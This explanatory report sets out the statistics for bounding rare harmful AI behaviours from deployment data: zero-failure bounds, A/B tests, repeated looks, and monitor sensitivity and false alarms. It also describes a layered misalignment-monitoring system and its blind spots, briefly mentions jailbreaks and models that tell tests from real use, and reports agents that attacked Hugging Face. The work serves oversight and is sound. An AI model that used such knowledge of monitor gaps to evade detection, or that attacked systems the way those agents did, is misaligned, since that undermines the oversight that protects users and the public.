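# Statistical limits on detecting rare harmful AI behaviors from deployment data

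## What deployment data record and what has to be estimated

Deployment data are records of an AI system's interactions in real use, rather than in tests that researchers design. Companies that develop large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records partly to work out how often a model does something it should not. Some of these behaviors, such as lying about its use of a tool or writing sexual content that the company forbids, are minor and common enough to count. Others, such as providing a usable recipe for a chemical weapon, would matter even if they happened only once.

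For the most serious behaviors, the recorded count may be zero. That is hard to interpret, because the system may be safe, or it may be dangerous but little used, or its failures may have gone unnoticed. Tests before release are too small to settle the question alone. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day. Deployment records are attractive as evidence because they are so large.

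### What a developer logs

A log entry contains the user's prompt and the model's reply. If the model worked as an agent (carrying out a task by operating other software), the entry also contains its tool calls and their results. It doesn't record what happens afterwards, so if a user asks about pesticides and later poisons somebody, the log contains only the conversation. A person or a program later judges whether the entry shows a failure.

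Researchers make that judgement for a small part of the traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI first removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve models. ChatGPT was receiving some 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so even if each conversation had ten messages, the sample was roughly 0.002% of the traffic over those months. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

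Automated classifiers monitor more broadly, and what they can examine depends on what the developer keeps. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced a rule that it keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, while consumer plans stay under their earlier terms (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). Anthropic says some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage, only becomes visible across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small set of approved reviewers gains access when, for example, the automated system flags something. After 30 days the company deletes whatever the system has not flagged, so there may be no record of the conversation behind a harm that surfaces three months later.

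Some use may leave no record with the developer. Business customers objected to the 30-day rule, and Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from it. Anthropic plans to let these customers keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control, in phases from fall 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a system for monitoring business use without retaining prompts and outputs. Safety monitoring continues under both plans, but a developer that later builds a better classifier will have less old traffic to run it on.

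### How large the logs are

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 29, 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. Google reported a billion monthly Gemini app users in August 2026, and Meta claimed more than a billion monthly users for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, which collects these figures, warns against comparing them directly because OpenAI counts weekly users and its competitors count monthly users.

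The current number of interactions has to be estimated from the number of users, because OpenAI's message figures are a year older than the user count. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* reported a company figure of more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024. Soon afterwards, Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* gave more than 3 billion, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. If people today write as many messages each as they did then, 1.2 billion users send about 5 billion a day. This estimate may well be low, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), based on a 0.1% sample of recently created accounts, found that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

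Software also calls models directly, without a chat window, and companies measure this traffic in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute earlier in 2026, and Google's equivalent has reached 32 billion, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. OpenAI's figure comes to about 22 trillion tokens a day, which could be 22 billion requests averaging 1,000 tokens each or 220 million agent tasks averaging 100,000.

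The size of a record and the failure rate both depend on what counts as one interaction. In this report, an interaction is one unit of use that can fail or not fail, which may be a reply, a conversation or an agent's whole task. If one reply in a million contains a certain failure and each conversation has ten replies, about one conversation in 100,000 contains a failure, assuming the failures occur in different conversations. For agents, the difference between the rate per tool call and the rate per task is even larger, because a single task can involve hundreds of calls. A failure rate is therefore meaningless without its unit, and comparing two systems requires using the same unit for both.

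### Failure rate and upper bound

The failure rate, written *p*, is the probability that one interaction contains a given harmful behavior. Developers can't observe *p* directly, so they estimate it from the number of interactions and the number of failures they observe.

A die shows how this works when there are no failures. Someone throws a possibly loaded die 20 times and gets no sixes. A fair die would do this with probability (5/6)²⁰, or about 2.6%, so a fair die is a poor explanation. A die that lands on six one time in ten would do it 12% of the time, which is unremarkable. If the rate of sixes were about 14%, the probability of getting none in 20 throws would be 5%. That rate is the upper bound at 95% confidence, the highest rate that the data do not rule out, because any higher rate would produce no sixes less than 5% of the time. For long records with no failures, the bound is close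 to 3 divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that the true rate lies below a particular bound. Suppose someone throws each of 1,000 fair dice 17 times and calculates an upper bound on each die's rate of sixes. About 45 dice will show no six, and their bound will be 16.2%, which is wrong because the true rate is 16.7%. The other 955 will show at least one six and get a higher, correct bound. The procedure is therefore right for about 95% of the dice, but wrong for every die that showed no six. If none of the dice had a six on them, all 1,000 would show no six and the same 16.2% bound would be correct every time.

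Dice from the two drawers can produce identical records, so turning the bound into a probability about the die in hand requires knowing what was in the drawer beforehand. Similarly, saying that an AI system with a clean record is "safe with 95% probability" requires both the data and an assumption about how likely a dangerous system was in the first place.

### Rate, count and harm

Knowing the failure rate *p* exactly is not enough to determine how safe a system is, because the expected number of failures, *N* × *p*, also depends on the number of interactions, *N*. At a billion interactions a day, a failure with a rate of one in a billion happens once a day on average. Some days have no failures and others have two or three, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

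| Failure rate per interaction | Expected failures per day, at 1 billion interactions a day | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one on a given day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 365,000 | practically certain |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 365 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.1% |

The last column follows from 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent interactions. Jones and colleagues use a more general version, 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), in which each prompt has its own probability of producing the behavior. In both versions, the chance grows with the number of interactions even though the system doesn't change. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak may fail thousands of times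 in testing and then work after a million attempts in deployment.

The third quantity is expected harm, which is the expected number of failures multiplied by the average damage per failure. A rarer behavior can have the higher expected harm. For example, if one behavior occurs in 1 of every 100,000 interactions and does $1 of damage each time, then at a billion interactions a day it happens 10,000 times on average and does $10,000 of damage. A behavior that occurs in 1 of every billion interactions and does $1 million of damage happens once a day on average, but does $1 million of damage. This calculation requires a reliable estimate of the average damage, which the data may not provide when harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total.

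### The claim and its conditions

The best argument that billions of uses without a catastrophe show a system to be safe starts with the deployment record, which is far larger than any test set. Real users also make requests that no tester would think of, and some try hard to make the system misbehave. Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures arise only once a model meets the full range of real use. Models are also less likely to mistake real use for a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell the two apart, the model labeled real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, so its good behavior in deployment is less likely to be a response to being tested. On this argument, a system with any appreciable tendency toward catastrophe would have shown it by now. Some risk may remain,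 but the risk per use must be tiny.

The arithmetic behind the conclusion is the upper bound of 3/*N*, and the bound is valid under five conditions.

1. Somebody or something notices the failures. *N* can only include interactions in which a failure would have come to light.
2. The data contain the dangerous situations. A model that nobody has asked for help with a weapon has had no occasion to refuse or to comply.
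3. The interactions are independent of one another. A thousand people pasting the same prompt from a forum supply much less information than a thousand people with problems of their own.
4. The system stays the same, both through the period of the record and afterwards. Developers replace models, rewrite the instructions that come with them, and connect them to new tools.
5. The failure type is defined in advance, since "no catastrophe" means little until someone has said what would have counted as one.

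In an undated post on measuring alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend), OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehavior and that results depend on the workloads a model encounters. When its safeguards block an action, the data don't show what the model would have done without the block. The company also accepts that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not suffice for the next. It expects some consequential failures to be too rare to appear in routine traffic, so it uses other AI agents to search for them.

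The record still has some value when these conditions fail. Each can fail slightly or badly, and for most of them an analyst can calculate, or at least bracket, how much the bound loosens.

### A worked example

The calculations use a hypothetical assistant that has handled 10 billion conversations in one year. All of them were logged, and nobody has seen a catastrophe in any of them. Each conversation counts as one interaction, and a catastrophe is a conversation in which the assistant's words or actions cause deaths on a mass scale. This volume is plausible, since ChatGPT, at 3 billion messages a day, handles 10 billion messages in under four days.

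If all five conditions hold, the 95% upper bound on the assistant's failure rate is 3 divided by 10 billion, or about one catastrophe in 3.3 billion conversations. This bound still allows up to three expected catastrophes in a second year with the same traffic, or up to thirty if use grows tenfold. The example also omits several figures that could change the bound: the share of catastrophes that the monitoring would catch, the share of conversations in which a catastrophe was possible at all, the number of separate users, and the number of model versions used during the year.

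## What can be concluded when no failure has been seen

The 3 in the rule of three comes from a short calculation. If each interaction fails with probability *p*, it goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent interactions all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This probability shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* (for *p* = 0.01 it is −0.01005). So *N* × *p* is about 2.996, and *p* is about 3/*N*.

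Medical journals have discussed the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and regulatory guidance calls for it when a side effect never appeared in a drug's trials. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their example, as retold in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has caused none in 167 patients, so the upper bound on its rate of serious reactions is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known rate. Lowering the bound to the old agent's rate would take 2,000 patients without a reaction.

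Surgeons made the same mistake with keyhole operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues collected published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the series, the upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations.

A clean record doesn't determine how far below the bound the failure rate is. Over *N* interactions, a flawless system always produces a clean record, a system with a failure rate of 1/(10*N*) does so 90% of the time, one with a rate of 1/*N* does so 37% of the time, and one at the bound does so 5% of the time.

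### The exact bound and small samples

Solving the equation without the approximation gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*). The rule of three overestimates this bound, badly when *N* is very small. The exact bound is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which statisticians have used since 1934. After *k* failures, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the failure rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer failures is 5%.

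| Interactions without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*N* | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 300% | 216% |
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 33% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 16% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 7.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 patients. In 1997, Jovanovic and Levy proposed 3/(*N* + 1), assuming that every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand. Browne suggested 3/(*N* + 1.7) in a letter printed in Browne and Eddings (2002), *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*. This is within about 1% of the exact value from *N* = 3 upwards. Browne also complains in the letter that few nonstatisticians know the exact formula, but the letter gives that formula with 0.95 in place of 0.05, which makes the bound 58 times too low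 for large samples.

These corrections don't matter for deployment data, but they do for small AI tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator on 20 components that should not have triggered it. None did, and the exact upper bound on its false-alarm rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance set in advance. Many AI evaluations instead use an interval based on the bell curve. When there are no failures, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that 20 clean trials prove the rate is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) advises against such intervals for small tests.

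Other confidence levels only require replacing the 0.05 with α, the accepted chance of error, which gives an exact bound of 1 − α^(1/*N*) (Carter and Woolson, 2004, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*). For large *N*, the bound is about 4.6/*N* at 99% confidence and 6.9/*N* at 99.9%. Reducing the chance of error fifty-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, takes only 2.3 times as much data for the same bound. Some software reports a two-sided 95% interval, which reserves half the error for the lower end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that this interval has 97.5% confidence when there are no failures. Its upper end is about 3.7/*N*.

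### When failures have occurred

After one failure, the calculation has to include the probability of seeing exactly one as well as the probability of seeing none:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ + *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹ = 0.05

For large *N*, the solution is about 4.7/*N*. Each further failure adds another term to the left side.

| Failures seen | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound | 99.9% upper bound |
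| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3.0/*N* | 4.6/*N* | 6.9/*N* |
| 1 | 1/*N* | 4.7/*N* | 6.6/*N* | 9.2/*N* |
| 2 | 2/*N* | 6.3/*N* | 8.4/*N* | 11.2/*N* |
| 3 | 3/*N* | 7.8/*N* | 10.0/*N* | 13.1/*N* |

The first observed failure raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate by only 58%. It also proves that the system can fail, a possibility that no record without failures can rule out.

The number of failures and *N* have to refer to the same unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody can calculate the rate per response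 from the report.

Another error is to add bounds together. Suppose a developer looks for ten types of failure and finds none in *N* interactions. Adding the ten bounds of 3/*N* gives 30/*N* for the chance that an interaction contains any of them. This is far too pessimistic, because "any of the ten" is also an event that has not happened in *N* interactions, so its bound is 3/*N*. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities.

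### How much data a bound takes

By the same formula, a developer planning a study needs about 3/*p* interactions without a failure to rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean interactions needed, 95% confidence | Clean interactions needed, 99.9% confidence | Days at 1 billion interactions a day, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 | 0.000003 (0.3 seconds) |
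| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 69,000 | 0.00003 (3 seconds) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 690,000 | 0.0003 (26 seconds) |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6.9 million | 0.003 (4 minutes) |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 69 million | 0.03 (43 minutes) |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 690 million | 0.3 (7 hours) |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 6.9 billion | 3 |

The exact numbers are slightly lower. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 2,995 failure-free trials for a rate of 1 in 1,000, and Kaur gives 299,572 for 1 in 100,000.

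Existing test sets are far too small to reach the lower rows of the table. The largest of the eight safety test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, so a perfect score puts an upper bound of 1 in 701 on the failure rate. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the bound is 1 in 174. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 such requests would have a 59% chance of completing AdvBench without a failure. Kaur considers 100,000 independent trials the most a test could feasibly include.

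A chatbot that handles a billion interactions a day gets through 100,000 in about nine seconds. If the five conditions hold, three days of this traffic with no failures are enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion, so the volume of data doesn't prevent a developer from bounding very low rates. But only checked interactions count, so OpenAI's sample of 1.3 million conversations could give an upper bound of about 1 in 430,000 at best.

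### Why the bound does not protect future use

A system that has shown no failures in *N* interactions may still be likely to fail in the next *N*. If the true failure rate is 3/*N*, the next *N* interactions will bring three failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 95%. If the rate is 1/*N*, that chance is still 63%.

Having more users doesn't help a developer rule out failures in the following year. With ten times the traffic, a clean year, meaning one with no observed failures, gives an upper bound on the failure rate per interaction that is ten times lower, but the next year also has ten times as many interactions. Either way, at 95% confidence, the clean year is compatible with up to three expected failures in the next. A developer can lower that number with a clean record that is long compared with the period it has to cover. To show with the same confidence that a system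 will cause less than one expected failure per century, a developer needs 300 clean years at constant traffic, whether the system handles a thousand interactions a day or a billion. Researchers who judge self-driving cars by test mileage face the same problem.

Three is the highest expected number of failures consistent with the clean record, not a forecast. Using the bound as a cautious estimate can make a danger look smaller. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-alarm rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. A doctor who used this limit as the actual rate would give the baby only about a 2% chance of having the disorder, because a higher false-alarm rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness. Assuming that the test never gives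 false alarms would raise the chance to 100%. Winkler and colleagues combined the record with expert opinion and estimated about 5%.

### Comparing two versions

To find out whether a new version fails more often than the old one, developers can run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of the two versions and compares the results. When neither version fails, the test gives an upper bound on each version's failure rate but no evidence about which is safer. If one version has fewer users, its bound is higher, but that doesn't mean it fails more often. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about small series of surgical operations.

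Suppose the old version fails five times and the new one never does, in arms of the same size. If the two versions had equal failure rates, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either arm, and the probability that all five occurred in the old version's arm would be (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. With four failures, the probability would be 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The old version therefore has to fail at least five times before a new version with no failures can count as an improvement at that threshold.

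Detecting a doubling takes more. If the new version fails twice as often, two thirds of all failures will come from its arm, compared with half if nothing has changed. The question is how many failures it takes to tell these shares apart. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling, which statisticians call 80% power. A standard approximation then gives the total number of failures, *D*:

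*D* = [(1.645 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.842 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 54

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. On average, 18 of the 54 failures come from the old version and 36 from the new one. If the old version fails once in a million interactions, 18 failures take 18 million interactions, and the new version needs the same number. The total is 36 million, twelve times the number of interactions without a failure needed to rule out a rate of one in a million.

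Kaur's simulations agree with this calculation. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from 0.5% with 80% power required about 3,679 prompts per arm, which would produce roughly 55 failures in total. A two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per arm.

An A/B test can detect a large increase in the failure rate much sooner than a small one. If the old version fails once per million interactions and the new one fails ten times as often, detecting the change takes about eight failures, or fewer than a million interactions per arm. Detecting a 10% increase from the same starting rate takes about 2,700 failures, or 1.3 billion interactions per arm.

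If the old version fails once in a billion interactions, detecting a doubling of that rate in the new version takes 18 billion interactions with each version. A service with a billion interactions a day that splits its traffic evenly would need 36 days. If it gave the new version only 1% of its traffic to limit the damage, that version would take nearly five years to reach 18 billion interactions. If the developer already knew the old failure rate almost exactly from a long record, the new version would need only 8 or 9 billion interactions.

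Drug researchers use large comparison groups for the same reason. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, set its sample size at 1,250 patients because that number seemed feasible within two years. If none of these patients had liver problems, the upper bound on the rate would be 2.4 in 1,000. But about 16 cases were expected in a group of that size, so the study added two comparison groups, one of them with 10,000 patients from a different period.

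The result of a comparison can also depend on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemma. GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in 6.1% of its replies and Gemma almost never did, but Gemma failed to refuse substantially more often, at a rate of 14.1%. The ratio between their failure rates therefore depended on whether gibberish counted as a failure.

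### Looking at the data repeatedly

Checking deployment data every day raises the chance of an error for most statistical procedures, but not for the bound from a clean record, provided that the count starts at a date fixed in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million. The claim that the rate is at most 3/*N* after *N* clean interactions becomes false only if the record is still clean after 3 million interactions, which has a probability of 5%. Before that point, the bound is above the true rate however often someone checks, and stopping earlier makes the claim more cautious. When the blog Decision Science News simulated analysts who stopped halfway to the first defect, almost all of their upper bounds were above the true rate.

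Restarting the count after a failure removes this protection. Over 100 million interactions, the same system fails about 100 times, and about five of the gaps between failures are longer than 3 million interactions. An analyst who calculates the upper bound from the longest clean stretch will almost certainly get one below the true failure rate. A company that advertises "no incidents since March" has chosen its starting date by looking at the data, so the rule of three doesn't apply to its claim unless something else justifies the date.

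The bounds for one or more failures also lose their 95% confidence if the analyst repeatedly recalculates them as data come in. Each bound is right at least 95% of the time for a sample size chosen in advance, but every additional look adds another chance that one of them will be wrong. A/B tests have the same problem. If someone compares two identical versions at ten evenly spaced points, using a two-sided 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A team that stops at the first significant difference will often conclude that a harmless update made the system worse.

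The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the planned looks. With ten looks, each gets 0.5%. With daily looks for a year, each gets about 0.014%, and the upper bound while no failure has occurred rises from 3/*N* to 8.9/*N*. This correction is stricter than necessary because successive looks share most of their data. Confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every look simultaneously, usually need less data to reach the same bound.

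### The bound for the hypothetical assistant

With no catastrophes seen, the 95% upper bound on the assistant's catastrophe rate is 3 in 10 billion conversations. At 99.9% confidence, the bound rises to 6.9 in 10 billion. If one catastrophe had been seen, the 95% bound would be 4.7 in 10 billion.

Comparing the failure rates of two versions is impractical when the rates are this low. If the assistant's true rate were at the 95% upper bound, detecting a doubling would take 60 billion conversations per arm, or twelve years of its entire traffic. The developer would also have to let about 54 catastrophes happen during the test.

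## Failures that the monitoring misses

A failure is counted only if the developer logs the interaction, a monitor (usually a classifier or another language model) reads the log and flags the failure, and a reviewer confirms the flag. The count can therefore be zero even when failures have occurred.

Suppose the developer logs everything and the reviewers make no mistakes. A failure then enters the count with probability share read × *s*, where *s* is the monitor's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a failure that did occur. With no confirmed failures, the rule of three applies to the rate of counted failures:

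*p* × share read × *s* ≤ 3/*N*

The upper bound on the failure rate itself is therefore 3/(*N* × share read × *s*). Incomplete logs and careless reviewers each multiply the denominator by a further factor below 1, which raises the bound. If reviewers dismiss one true flag in five, the bound rises by 25%. The table gives the bound in failures per billion conversations, after 10 billion conversations with no confirmed failure.

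| Share of logs read | *s* = 100% | *s* = 90% | *s* = 50% | *s* = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 10% | 3 | 3.3 | 6 | 30 |
| 1% | 30 | 33 | 60 | 300 |

The formula assumes that the monitor reads a random share of the logs. A developer that selects riskier conversations instead may catch more failures for the same effort, but it can claim a lower bound only if it knows what share of the failures its selection contains.

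In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automated check with human review on their company's agent, which takes food and drink orders in conversation. The check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch. From that result alone, an analyst would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3%, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The language model behind the monitoring had detected many such problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes counted as a failure because the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. This is a small sample from one company's product, but it shows how a monitor can detect a failure without counting it.

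Sensitivity also varies with the type of failure. Zhang and colleagues found that the model was best at detecting errors visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, and worst at detecting errors that only show up when someone compares several turns, such as a wrong item in the cart. A developer therefore needs a separate value of *s* for each harmful behavior.

### False alarms

When failures are rare, almost all of a monitor's flags are false alarms. If a failure occurs once in 100 million interactions and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, it raises about 10,000 false alarms per failure on average, even if it catches every failure. If it misses half of them, it raises about 20,000 false alarms for each failure it catches.

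Computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. If a detector catches every break-in record and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of those records, the share falls to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even when the detector catches every break-in record. Axelsson expected a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon ignore all of them.

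Half of a monitor's flags will be correct only if it is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to flag a failure as to flag a harmless interaction, where *p* is the failure rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent crime, gives this ratio as 99 for an event with a rate of 1 in 100. It estimates that COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts, has a ratio of 4.3. A failure that occurs once in 100 million interactions would require a ratio of about 100 million.

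False alarms don't raise the upper bound as long as reviewers check every flag and recognize the true ones. But they take up reviewers' time, and if reviewers can check only a random fifth of the flags, the bound is five times higher. A developer that makes its monitor more sensitive may gain nothing unless its reviewers can also check more flags.

Developers can reduce this work by monitoring in stages, with a monitor that needs little compute for all traffic and more compute-intensive ones for whatever it flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer system that the company uses mainly on its internal traffic. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. In the second, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. In the third,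 an investigating agent reconstructs the case. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the conversation with outside evidence, such as network logs, before the system alerts a person.

Each layer can also miss true failures. If three layers each forward 90% of the failures that reach them, the system catches 73%. Three layers that each wrongly forward 1 in 100 harmless interactions would together forward one in a million if their mistakes were independent, but a chemistry teacher's question that looks suspicious to one classifier will often look suspicious to the next. According to Diario TI (2026), false alarms still prevent OpenAI from running round-the-clock alerts for all of its workloads.

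### Correcting a measured rate

When there are too many flags to check, a developer can try to correct the measured rate, which is the share of interactions that the monitor flags. Epidemiologists do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If *m* is the measured rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the flags consist of true ones and false ones:

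*m* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues applied the estimator to HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve of the women (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, the same kind of test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 women without HIV. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated share of women with HIV to 2.4%.

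That estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. The standard error comes from this formula, in which *n* is the number of people tested, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers with and without the disease in the separate study:

SE² = [*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *p*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀] / (*s* − *f*)²

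Most of the uncertainty in the HIV estimate comes from the last term in the brackets, because *n*₀ was only 32. Deployment data can make *n* very large, but this doesn't shrink the other two terms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that with unlimited test data, the width of the interval depends only on the cases that people labeled by hand.

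The correction is unreliable when the true failure rate is far below the false-alarm rate. With a failure rate of one in 100 million, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a perfect monitor, the measured rate is 1.0001 in 10,000, and real failures account for only the last digit. If the developer's estimate of the false-alarm rate is off by 1%, the corrected failure rate is off by one in a million, which is 100 times the true value. People would have to label about 4 trillion harmless interactions by hand to reduce the standard error to half the true failure rate.

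With few labels, the corrected rate can even be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For a film catalog, the judge's false-alarm rate came from only three labeled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative rates to zero. This is reasonable because a true rate can't be negative, but a reader who sees only the zero could mistake an imprecise estimate for evidence that there were no failures.

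The correction is also useless when the monitor flags nothing. If there are no false alarms, *m* and *f* are both zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of zero whether the monitor catches 90% of failures or 1%. An upper bound of 3/(*N* × share read × *s*) is more informative because it rises as the sensitivity *s* falls, but it requires a value for *s*.

### Measuring sensitivity

A developer can estimate a monitor's sensitivity by planting known failures in the traffic and counting how many it flags. The planted cases can be recordings of real incidents, attacks that testers stage, or conversations that a model writes. If the monitor catches all *n* of them, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n* on the share of failures it misses. The corresponding lower bound on the monitor's sensitivity is about 97% with 100 cases and 86% with 20.

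OpenAI tested its strengthened monitors by replaying the recorded behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that, in the replay, the monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the real attack breached Hugging Face's systems. One detected case only rules out a sensitivity below 5%. OpenAI had also strengthened the monitors in response to this same incident, so a new incident would be a harder test. OpenAI also uses simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but according to Diario TI, the company's account gives no detection rates.

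Even a large set of planted cases measures only the monitor's sensitivity to similar failures. Testers tend to plant failures they can imagine, and they may tune the monitor on similar examples. OpenAI found that monitors running on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those running on two sister models, but said that part of the advantage came from instructions it had optimized for Sol.

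Reports from people provide another check. IT Brief UK writes that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is good evidence that the monitor catches failures employees notice. Failures too subtle for employees to notice may well escape the monitor too, so its sensitivity to failures overall could be much lower.

Random audits of unflagged traffic can find failures that nobody anticipated or reported. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag to the second layer of monitoring, partly because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. Traffic from its internal coding agents and from the training of its most advanced models goes straight to the second layer.

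Suppose the probes flag 100 real failures in a month, and the 5% sample contains two that the probes missed. That suggests about 40 missed failures in all the traffic, so the probes caught roughly 100 of 140, or 71%. The 95% upper bound for a count of two is 6.3, which corresponds to 126 missed failures and a sensitivity of 44%. If the sample contained no missed failures, there could still be 60 in all the traffic by the rule of three, so the sensitivity could be as low as 63%.

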